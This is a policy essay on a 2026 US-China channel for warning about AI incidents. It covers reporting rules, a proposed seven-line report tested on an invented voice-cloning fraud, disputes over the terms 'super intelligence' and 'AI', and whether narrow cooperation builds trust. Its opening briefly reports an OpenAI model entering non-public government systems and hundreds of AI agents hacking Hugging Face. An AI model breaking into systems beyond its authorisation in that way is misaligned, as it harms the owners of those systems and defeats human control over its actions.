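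Two events in 2026 could count as incidents "involving its models". In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that act without step-by-step instructions, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Lim and Kok. If either government learned of a similar incident at one of its companies, it might want to tell the other before anyone mistook it for a state attack.

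The channel as announced does not cover deepfakes or biometric misuse. Neither government's statement mentions them, and they fit Bessent's description poorly. In a deepfake fraud, the model usually works as its maker intended, and a criminal misuses it. The victim's government may also not know whose model the criminal used, and therefore which country should send the warning.

A forged military order might count as a threat to national security under the broader American proposal from September, but an ordinary fraud, a leaked face database or a false match at a police station almost certainly would not. The two governments will have to add such cases if they want the channel to handle them.

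### Who reports to whom

People use the word "reporting" for three activities. Companies report to their own regulators, usually in confidence and under a legal deadline, so that officials can help them and check whether they obeyed the law. Researchers and volunteers collect incidents in public databases, mostly from news stories, to find patterns over months or years. Governments may also warn each other, choosing what to disclose and when.

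Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, so these warnings depend heavily on what companies are required to report to officials in their own country. Lim and Kok note that the American proposal does not include private companies.

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set short deadlines. They divide incidents into four levels, and companies must report the top three. An incident reaches the lowest of those three levels if, for example, it exposes the personal information of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan. An operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, has one hour to tell the police and its industry regulator. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office.

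Officials also have deadlines. For incidents in the top two levels, an industry regulator must inform the CAC and the police ministry within half an hour, and a provincial office must inform the CAC within an hour. National officials should therefore learn of a serious attack on critical infrastructure within an hour and a half, and of a serious attack on any other company within five hours.

In the United States, a 2022 law known as CIRCIA requires critical infrastructure companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA estimated in 2024 that these duties would cover more than 316,000 organisations, but they bind companies only once the agency's final rule takes effect, and it missed its October 2025 date for issuing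 that rule. Under the law, regulators may not punish a company on the basis of its report alone, and journalists cannot obtain the report through a public records request.

California has had a separate rule for the largest AI developers since January 2026. They must tell the state's emergency services office about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously injured. The definition mainly covers catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control.

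The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, takes a broader view. Its 2025 common framework for AI incidents lists 29 pieces of information that a report could contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts the framework. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment.

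| Scheme | What people report | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity rules | Incidents that damage networks, systems or data, above set thresholds | 1 to 4 hours | Police, industry regulators or the cyberspace authorities |
| US CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA |
| California's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents at large AI developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | State emergency services, or another authority in urgent cases |
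| OECD framework | Harm from developing, using or running AI | No deadline | Whoever adopts the framework |
| US-China channel | "Serious incidents" | "Promptly" | The other government |

The two national cyber schemes cover incidents that damage computers or data. If a cloned voice persuades an accountant to send money, neither is damaged, so a company could lose millions and have nothing to report. The 4.3 million yuan that the Fuzhou company lost to a face-swapping fraudster would also have been below China's loss threshold. Of the schemes in the table, only the OECD's clearly covers this kind of case, because it defines an incident by the harm and counts any use of AI that leads to it. But the framework is voluntary, and China is not an OECD member.

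American banks have another route, the suspicious activity report, which they must file with the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, usually within 30 days of detecting a suspicious payment. Since November 2024 the bureau has asked them to add a set phrase when they suspect a deepfake, so that analysts can search for these cases. The reports help investigators, but a 30-day deadline is much too long for a warning.

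### A report of seven lines

Seven items of information, rather than the OECD's 29, would be enough for the two governments to warn each other, and officials in both countries already ask companies for most of the seven. The Chinese rules and CIRCIA both cover the time, the system affected, the impact and the response. The idea of classifying an incident by the harm it does comes from the OECD framework. Stating how confident the sender is matters more between rivals than between a company and its regulator, because a rival may otherwise read a guess as an accusation.

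An invented case shows how the form could work. Criminals clone the voice of a senior US Treasury official from recorded speeches. At 9:30 on a Tuesday morning in July, they use it to phone the Shanghai subsidiary of an American bank and order staff to move 30 million yuan, about 4.4 million dollars, for what they say is a secret sanctions inquiry. An employee makes the transfer, but at 11:00 a colleague becomes suspicious and calls the police. At 15:00, which is 3:00 in New York, Beijing sends Washington this report.

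| Line | What the sender gives | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the incident began and when the sender learned of it, in universal time | Began 01:30; police learned of it at 03:00 |
| System | The kind of AI, and the product if known | Voice cloning suspected; product unknown |
| Type of harm | A category from an agreed list | Fraud by impersonating an official |
| Severity | 1 (contained) to 4 (could endanger the financial system or start a military crisis) | 3: criminals probably have targets in both countries |
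| Confidence | A separate rating for each main claim | Medium that the official did not call; medium that AI made the voice; no view on who did it |
| Action taken | What the sender has already done | Bank recovered 18 million yuan; police warned other banks in Shanghai |
| Contact | A duty desk and a reference number | Desk open day and night, in Chinese and English |

Washington can now ask the official, which Beijing cannot do. The answer raises the assessment from medium confidence to near certainty. American officials then have until the banks open to send out a warning. When the same voice calls the bank's head office at 9:15, the payments staff hang up and call the Treasury. Washington then tells Beijing, under the same reference number, that a second attempt has failed.

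The example favors the system because the criminals leave almost twelve hours between their calls. If they called both offices at once, the report could only help recover the money. Washington would also have learned of the first call more slowly if it had gone to New York. The bank might have told nobody outside the company for days, because it would not have regarded the call as a cyber incident.

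The form leaves out names, account numbers and the recording itself. The recipient of a general warning doesn't need account numbers, and the police and banks that would need them to freeze the money could exchange them through their existing contacts.

The list of harms needs similar care. It could include financial loss, physical injury, disruption of essential services and the risk that a government mistakes a fake order for a real one. American officials should refuse a category such as "harmful information", which Beijing could use against satire, even if that made the rest of the agreement harder to reach.

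Human-rights groups could object that so short a list also excludes the abuses they care most about. The OECD counts human-rights violations as harm, and a wrongful arrest after a false face match would qualify. However, no government is likely to warn a rival about the conduct of its own police. Journalists, lawyers and researchers document these abuses instead, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can add to, includes the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. Such databases miss whatever the press cannot report, so they probably record American abuses far more fully than Chinese ones. A channel between the governments would not correct this imbalance.

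### What a government would hesitate to reveal

A report can expose the sender's weaknesses. If an American company's model broke into another company's computers, Beijing would learn from an honest account what the model could do and which safeguards had failed. The governments agreed to the channel during a dispute over American models. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation groundless.

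Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes starting with limited information, which would reveal less, but warns that distrust could hinder even this, EconoTimes reports. This approach works better for fraud than for misbehaving models, because when a criminal clones a voice, the embarrassing secrets are mostly the criminal's and both governments want to stop the fraud. Deepfake fraud might therefore be an easier first use of the channel than the incidents Bessent described, though those are more dangerous.

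A government could also lie, either by inventing an incident to see how the other responds or by sending a partly true report that points towards someone it wants to blame. The seven lines limit what it can gain by lying, because the recipient only has to check a fact and reply. Washington would have asked its official about the Shanghai call even if it distrusted Beijing's account.

Silence is harder to deal with, since the recipient can't tell whether the other government hid an incident or never heard of it. The two countries' different deadlines make this worse. Chinese officials, who are used to hearing from companies within hours, might mistake a three-day American delay for concealment when the company simply had not reported yet. A fair rule would count the deadline from when the government itself concludes that an incident is serious, and would require the report to give both that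 time and the time of the incident. Journalists or companies would later reveal some of the incidents a government had withheld, but probably not all.

### How serious is serious enough

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody knows which incidents would justify using the channel. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

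The threshold matters even more for fraud because it is so common. The FBI received about 61 complaints a day about AI-related scams in 2025. If an urgent line carried them all, people would soon stop reading it. If it carried only catastrophes, the operators might go years without a message and forget how to handle one.

The governments could exchange urgent reports and monthly summaries. A government would send an urgent report only if it rated the severity at 3 or 4 and thought that harm could reach the other country within a day. All other incidents would go in a monthly summary of new methods, with totals and no personal details. A fraud that cost one company 4 million yuan would go in the summary. The Shanghai case would be urgent because the impersonated official and the bank were both American, which made another attempt in the United States likely.

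The same form would work for stolen face data with small changes. If thieves took face templates from a company that verified travellers in both countries, the reporting government would name the type of face check on the "system" line and tell the other government on the "action taken" line whether the company had switched it off. A report that named the affected product could help protect other companies that use it. The governments would not use the channel to report suspected espionage.

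### When nobody answers

Past American calls to China give reason for doubt. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, shortly after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.

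The balloon case shows that a better phone line would not solve the problem. Chinese officials received the request for a call and declined it because answering would have sent a political message.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. MacCarthy and Schonander, at Brookings, similarly propose that technical experts from the two governments meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce risks. The experts could also promise to contact each other between meetings about urgent events. Neither government would have to make concessions to get the other's cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander would also match any senior Chinese politician with an American of similar rank, and have both delegations bring technical experts, to avoid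 a repeat of the Geneva talks.

This is a sensible way to help officials who don't know whom to call, but it would help less if a government broke off regular contact to send a message. Beijing did this in August 2022, when it suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

The governments can make replying politically easier. A duty officer could acknowledge every written report without asking a minister for permission, and doing so would not mean accepting the report's claims. MacCarthy and Schonander also want export controls kept out of the AI talks. By the same logic, the channel should not depend on the trade consultations in which it began, or the next tariff dispute could close it. Military incidents would go through the separate arrangements that the two armed forces are supposed to be drawing up.

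Experts in Asia disagree about how much the channel will achieve. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises. Sun said the two sides would have to recognise shared vulnerabilities but would not need to trust each other first. Sun wants named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks such a mechanism is easy to achieve but wonders whether the two sides would use it effectively.

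Exchanging messages regularly would answer Harjani's question early. Operators of the link between Washington and Moscow test it every hour, and staff at a US-China desk could at least exchange a test message every day. Fraud reports would be a harder test, since someone would have to read them, check a fact and write back. If Beijing or Washington repeatedly failed to answer these reports, the other would know not to rely on the channel in a crisis.

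## Why do shared cyber and AI terms matter, and how are they agreed?

The White House says the incident channel is for "super intelligence" incidents, while the Chinese text of the same agreement refers to "artificial intelligence". Officials who answer a warning within hours have little time to ask what a word means, so some experts have tried to agree on terms in advance.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

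Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that he would officially rename AI because the name made the technology sound fake. *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (Lee, 2026) reports that on the same day a State Department official told diplomats who deal with international organisations to change the term in all their documents. Berkowitz notes that by the end of that week the White House was reporting that Xi had also agreed to the new term. The list of eight agreed points published by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, mentions no such agreement.

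| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US AI dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | AI incidents (人工智能事件) |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

When reporters asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of term and that the parties could talk further to seek consensus, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In the Chinese version, printed by Science and Technology Daily, the ministry itself uses only "artificial intelligence". Its statement stopped short of agreeing to use the American term, though Xi may have been more accommodating in private.

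Trump's executive order of 29 September defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the two terms currently mean the same thing in American law. The order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

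Superintelligence usually means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds. Senator Bernie Sanders means this when he calls for a ban on superintelligence, but the administration means AI in general when it promotes "Super Intelligence."

American officials also use both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". The Justice Department wants the new term used even in court filings "when appropriate", according to *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Goudsward, 2026). The State Department keeps the old term in legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

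Suppose an ordinary AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, and Washington reports an "SI incident". A translator in Beijing translates "SI" literally as *chaoji zhineng*. A duty officer who knows the phrase from debates about machines that outthink people might conclude that one had escaped. The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. If a laboratory did lose control of such a machine, Beijing might assume "SI" was just the usual American name for AI and react too slowly.

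"AI incident" is less alarming but very vague, covering problems with anything from a translation app to the most capable models. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the even broader "AI-related incidents", which could include a burglary at a data centre. Vague or frightening terms make it easier to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao and colleagues also raise this risk.

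The American definition also fits deepfakes awkwardly. It covers machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", but does not mention generated content. The OECD added "content" to its similar definition in 2023. A lawyer could still argue that the American definition covers voice cloners because they predict sounds.

The two governments could avoid most of this trouble by printing both terms in both languages at the top of every message and stating that they mean the same thing. Neither president would have to give up his preferred term. Below that, the sender would describe what the system was and what it did.

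### Older translation problems

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection against attackers). In English, the choice between the two words carries a political message. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the usual Chinese translation fits both names. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay by Yaqi Li in China Focus, argues that "safety" suggests a common risk, while "security" suggests an advantage over others. If that is right, an American who hears Chinese officials propose talks on "AI security" may expect to discuss hackers and spies when the officials meant malfunctions.

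Chinese engineers can specify which kind of *anquan* they mean when they need to. They use *gongneng anquan*, "functional safety", for ensuring that a machine doesn't hurt anyone when it fails, and *xinxi anquan*, "information security", for protection against intruders. A negotiator can therefore ask which kind a sentence refers to, or ask for an example.

"Information security" causes a more serious problem, because the disagreement is partly about policy. US federal law defines it as protecting information and computer systems from threats such as unauthorised access, disclosure and disruption. In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian countries proposed an International Code of Conduct for Information Security at the United Nations. The code asked states to curb information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability, so even a truthful article could count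 as a threat to information security.

American officials prefer "cybersecurity", which for them concerns systems and data, but using that word does not fully prevent misunderstanding. China's Cybersecurity Law defines the term in much the same technical way, but also bans using networks to incite subversion. China's guide for grading cyber incidents treats a hacked government website as more serious if it spreads illegal or harmful information widely. An American analyst who received a Chinese report of a "major" incident might look for stolen data when the damage was a political slogan on a home page.

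The English word "deepfake" implies deceit, but the term Chinese regulators use for synthetic media does not. "Deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in 2017. Chinese has a similarly negative word, *shendu weizao* ("deep forgery"), but regulators chose *shendu hecheng* ("deep synthesis"), which also covers uses such as a film studio making an actor look younger. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the term "digital forgery" for an image that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine picture of the victim. An obviously drawn sexual image of a colleague would probably fall outside that definition, though the Chinese rules could still apply.

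These differences would make any statistics the two countries exchanged misleading to compare. If China counted cases of deep synthesis and the United States counted deepfakes, the Chinese total could include labelled advertisements that deceived nobody.

### How experts have written glossaries

In 2011 the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank that organised unofficial diplomacy, published *Critical Terminology Foundations* with Moscow State University's Information Security Institute. Karl Rauscher led the American experts and Valery Yaschenko led the Russians. The two groups agreed on 20 terms, including "cyberspace", "cyber attack" and "cyber war". A second edition in 2014 brought the total to 40.

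The Russian and American teams first had to decide what to define. The Russians wanted to cover information as a whole, including what people say online, while the Americans wanted to discuss computer systems and data. They compromised by treating "cyber" as one part of the larger subject of information and defining only that part. This let the Russians maintain that the larger subject mattered without requiring the Americans to negotiate about speech.

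The experts then wrote one definition for each term. For example, they defined cybersecurity as the ability of cyberspace to resist intentional and unintentional threats, and to respond and recover. They agreed on some terms by leaving the disputed part for others to define. They defined cyber terrorism as the use of cyberspace for terrorist purposes "as defined by national or international law". The two countries disagree about who is a terrorist, so both could accept this definition and apply it to different people.

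The institute's work with China began with junk email. *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (2011), by Rauscher and Zhou Yonglin of the Internet Society of China, presented 46 voluntary practices that American and Chinese experts had agreed on for reducing it. American law lets a company send advertising until the recipient objects, while Chinese rules require the recipient's consent first. The experts did not need to reconcile those laws, because network operators can block bulk fraudulent messages that both forbid. Fraud with cloned voices is a similarly clear case.

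Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University took a different approach to AI. Their glossary of AI terms in national security, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, gives American and Chinese definitions in parallel. It came from a Track II dialogue that brings together nearly 40 people, according to China Focus, and private foundations pay for the dialogue. By June 2026 the two sides had met 14 times and each had issued three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

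Parallel definitions let the experts include a term without agreeing on a single meaning. Readers can compare what Chinese and American specialists mean by a word, but a message containing it remains ambiguous unless the sender says which definition applies. Li considers the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology, but Li is arguing for this kind of cooperation. That precision is also of little use to officials who have never seen the glossary, and Li acknowledges that no mechanism carries the glossary's definitions into NIST's work on standards.

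Governments can also write a glossary themselves. In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, published one with 227 nuclear terms, prepared by a working group that China chaired. The two countries have therefore already agreed on official vocabulary in a much more sensitive field than voice-cloning fraud, although the process took years and involved three other governments.

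### Drafting an entry for "synthetic media"

An entry for the two countries could combine the methods by giving one common definition and a note for each legal system. The following draft is an illustration, not an existing text.

> **Synthetic media (人工智能生成合成内容)** means images, sound or video that AI has generated, or has altered in a way that changes what a person would reasonably believe they show. The term applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and applying it to an item does not imply that the item is lawful or unlawful. *Chinese note:* Chinese law also covers text and virtual scenes, and applies its content rules to synthetic media. *American note:* US law restricts synthetic media only for specific harms, such as fraud or the publication of intimate images without consent.

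China's labelling rules already use the Chinese heading, so Chinese companies would not have to learn a new phrase. Each side would have to accept some losses.

| Wording | What China gives up | What the United States gives up |
|---|---|---|
| "Images, sound or video" | Text and virtual scenes in the common definition | Little, since California's labelling law covers the same three |
| "Altered so as to change what a person would reasonably believe" | Minor edits, such as restoring an old photo, which its deep synthesis rules cover | A simple test that software could apply without judgement |
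| "Whether or not anyone intends to deceive" | Nothing, since "deep synthesis" is already neutral | The accusation contained in "deepfake" |
| "Does not decide whether an item is lawful" | A basis for asking Americans to remove political content | A joint statement that satire is lawful |

The forged video of an American admiral and the labelled cartoon of a singing leader would both fit the common definition. An old riot video with a false date would not, because nobody has used AI on it.

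Sharpened photographs are harder to classify. AI that sharpens a blurred number plate may invent a digit, and a police officer could then think the picture shows a different car. The draft would count that photo as synthetic only if the change misled someone about what it shows, which a company can't easily know in advance. American and Chinese engineers might prefer a list of permitted edits, which would be clearer, but they would need to revise it whenever the software changed.

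The Chinese note would help an American company reading the entry understand the risk its users face, and leaving it out would not change Chinese law. Some Americans would still object to the note because it puts censorship into a joint document as if it were a technical detail.

### The UN cybercrime convention

Most glossary terms have no legal force. Agreeing on terms is much harder when they are legally binding, as in the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Russia proposed the treaty and China supported it. The United States, which already belonged to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, voted in 2019 against starting the negotiations.

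The negotiators disagreed even about the title. Russia wanted a treaty on the use of information and communications technology for criminal purposes, which could include almost any crime committed with a phone. Western governments preferred "cybercrime" and a short list of offences. The final title uses "cybercrime", with a long subtitle about crimes committed using technology systems. The convention lists the acts that countries must punish, such as breaking into a computer, interfering with data and sharing images of child sexual abuse, but it never defines cybercrime.

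In January 2023 China proposed adding an offence of spreading false information that could cause serious social disorder. Other governments did not accept it, and the adopted text contains no such offence. The text does require countries to outlaw theft or fraud that causes someone to lose property through deception over a technology system, which would cover the face-swapping fraud in Fuzhou.

The treaty is weaker on sexual deepfakes. Article 16 requires countries to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent, but it defines an intimate image as a visual recording that was "private at the time of the recording" and in which the person could reasonably expect privacy. A deepfake nude does not record a private moment, so a defence lawyer could argue that the article does not apply. Both American and Chinese law already deal with synthetic intimate images, so the two countries agree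 on more than the treaty covers.

The rules on evidence left the dispute over scope unresolved. A country can ask another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even if it is not on the treaty's list. Spreading false news of a disaster can meet that threshold in China, so Chinese police could ask the US government for help in finding someone who had posted it on an American platform. Washington could refuse because the act is not a crime in the United States, or if it believed that Beijing wanted to punish the person for political opinions.

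Digital-rights groups find these protections too weak because a government may refuse a request but does not have to, and two governments that both punish criticism would have no reason to refuse each other. Supporters answer that investigators need evidence held abroad to catch fraudsters and child abusers, and that the treaty bars countries from interpreting it as permission to suppress free expression. Both arguments have merit. American refusals could protect a dissident whose data is in California, but not one whose data is in a country friendlier to Beijing.

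China signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The United States had joined the consensus that adopted the text, but did not sign in Hanoi and said it was still reviewing the treaty. Countries can sign until 31 December 2026 or join later without signing. An administration that rejects global rules on AI seems unlikely to do either. The two governments therefore can't count on the convention as common ground on deepfake fraud, though they could borrow its description of the offence.

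### Do agreed words hide disagreement?

Sceptics can point to May 2026, when the United States and China both said they wanted a relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the two governments' accounts and calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity", since Washington came away with a package of deals and Beijing with a doctrine. The phrase helped the presidents end a summit on good terms, but the same ambiguity in a warning about an AI system could lead someone to act on the wrong meaning.

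Using a rival's phrase may also lend support to its policies. In 2018 the United States cast the only vote against a Chinese resolution at the UN Human Rights Council on "mutually beneficial cooperation". American diplomats objected that such language promoted Xi's view of world affairs and would weaken scrutiny of individual governments. Chinese officials could be equally wary of "super intelligence", which Trump presents as a name for what American companies have achieved. A careless glossary could spread either side's language by making it look like neutral technical vocabulary.

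A glossary with parallel entries reduces both dangers because it shows where the two countries disagree. An entry for "information security" could state that Chinese usage may include control of content and that American usage does not. An American could then cite the entry as a description of Chinese policy without accepting the policy. Someone might still quote only one of the definitions. The glossary could include a requirement to cite both together and a statement that no entry changes either country's law, but a government could ignore them.

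Parallel entries are too slow for the few words that officials must act on quickly. "Urgent", "suspected" and "confirmed" each need one shared meaning, with an example, because a duty officer should not have to consult two definitions before responding. The governments should also find these words easier to agree on than "security" or "false information", because they are less political.

Someone also has to keep the list of terms current. The EastWest Institute closed in 2021, so its cyber terms no longer have their American sponsor. Li suggests that NIST and TC260 each appoint someone to work with the Track II experts, which would bring the experts' definitions to standards writers without a diplomatic agreement. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts last updated their glossary eight months before the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence".

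## Does cooperation on narrow risks build trust?

An incident channel, a readable label or a joint glossary would be useful even if it led to nothing else. Some of the people who propose such steps also hope that officials who have handled a voice-cloning incident together will later find it easier to agree on harder issues, such as the use of AI in war.

If cooperation on narrow risks builds trust, two rivals that have worked together on a limited danger should each become more willing to rely on the other's word about a larger one, even when the other could gain by breaking it. A government doesn't need trust to rely on a rival to act in the rival's own interest. It only needs to understand that interest correctly. If collisions or scams become rarer, the cooperation has worked, but trust may not have changed. Better evidence would be that the governments later took a risk on each other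 that they would have refused before.

### How working together might change minds

The simplest way cooperation can build trust is by letting officials get to know each other. In 1974 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described how officials who regularly deal with the same foreign counterparts form working ties that their leaders do not closely control. An FBI agent in San Diego who has a contact in Beijing can call that person again about another case, even if the agent doesn't think well of the Chinese government.

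Cooperation also gives each side a record of how the other behaved. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played each other repeatedly and could cooperate or cheat. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod concluded that rivals can cooperate if they expect to meet again and can see how the other behaved. His conclusion supports repeated small exchanges, although in his account the prospect of future dealings matters more than trust.

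A government can also try to build trust by making a concession first. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that Washington announce small concessions, carry them out and invite Moscow to match them. Andrew Kydd later used game theory to work out when a concession persuades the other side, and found that it has to be risky enough that a government planning to exploit the other side would not make it. His evidence includes the large Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War.

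The most ambitious idea is that cooperation on one subject spreads to others. David Mitrany argued in 1943 that countries could build peace by running practical services together. Ernst Haas found some support for this in the 1950s, when six West European countries that had pooled their coal and steel industries went on to wider economic integration. But those countries shared institutions and an adversary. The United States and China share neither, so there is little reason to expect from Haas's case that cooperation would spread between them.

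### How much a kept promise teaches

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China means to cooperate. If it does, it will keep a given promise 90% of the time. If it does not, it will still keep the promise 60% of the time, because doing so is convenient. When China keeps the promise, the official's new belief should be

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

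where *p* is the earlier belief, *a* is the chance that a well-meaning partner keeps the promise, and *b* is the chance that an ill-meaning one does. One kept promise raises the belief from 50% to 60%. How far it moves depends on the gap between *a* and *b*.

| Promise | Well-meaning partner keeps it | Ill-meaning partner keeps it | Belief if kept | Belief if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 95% | 93% | 50.5% | 42% |
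| Moderate | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Costly | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

Keeping a promise that is easy to keep reveals almost nothing about a partner's intent, since nearly any partner would keep it. A broken promise also lowers trust more than a kept one raises it. After breaking one moderately demanding promise, China would have to keep four in a row before the official again thought good intent more likely than not.

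The official would learn little about China's intentions from cooperation on deepfake fraud, the subject on which the two governments most clearly agree. Even a government that wished the other nothing but harm would arrest criminals who rob its own citizens, so *a* and *b* are close together. The official would learn whether Chinese police answer messages and whether their information is accurate, which is useful for judging their competence.

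The arithmetic also treats each kept promise as independent evidence, but a patient rival could keep a dozen small promises so that the other side believes a large one it plans to break.

### Locks for Soviet warheads

Supporters of AI cooperation cite American help with Soviet nuclear safety more readily than any other case. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. It wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech intended partly for a Soviet audience.

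Jeffrey Ding's article "Keep your enemies safer" (2024) explains why later help was harder to give. A speech can convey the principle of a lock, but complex safety systems depend on know-how that engineers pick up by working side by side, and governments allow that only where some trust already exists. On this account, trust is both a condition of deeper cooperation and a possible result of it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the locks that a history of contact between specialists can make later cooperation possible.

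Later events fit this. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. After the Soviet Union collapsed, people from the same laboratories worked together to secure Russian nuclear material, and a wider American programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Trust between scientists did spread to new tasks. But the number of warheads deactivated measures disarmament, not trust, and Russia had other reasons to accept help, above all a shortage of money. Two decades of joint security work also did not protect the relationship between the governments. Moscow ended most of that work in late 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and Western countries imposed sanctions.

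Cooperation with China followed a similar course but achieved less. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that both countries were eager to cooperate after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China, as a latecomer, wanted to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories held exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended after American accusations, which Beijing denied, that China had stolen warhead designs.

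The governments tried again and opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI, an American non-profit. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, so their contacts have outlasted whatever trust the governments had. Thorpe, also writing for NTI, finds that the experts agree on plenty while official channels are down.

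### Warships that kept colliding

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian David Winkler blamed the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets close together. The two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972.

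Under the U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement, captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and they use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. Complaints go through naval attachés instead of ordinary diplomats, and the two navies meet every year to review the record. The agreement does not limit how many ships either side has or where they sail, and, because the Americans insisted, it sets no rules for submarines operating against each other. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staff settled it in two sessions of nine days because they kept the discussion practical.

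Incidents dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet ships then harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. Relations between the governments were about as bad as they had been in twenty years, so the agreement evidently did not depend on goodwill.

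The 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union became a model for other agreements, but it is less clear that trust spread with it. A 1973 protocol extended some of its protection to civilian ships, and in 1989 the two countries agreed on rules for dangerous military activities on land and in the air. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, which explains the 1989 agreement better than the naval meetings do. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang concludes that the 1972 agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation. In 1988, although both navies knew the rules, Soviet captains followed orders to bump two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there.

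The personal warmth rose and fell with politics. American and Russian delegations celebrated the fortieth anniversary of IncSea with vodka in Washington in 2012 (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). There was no celebration for the fiftieth, which came three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

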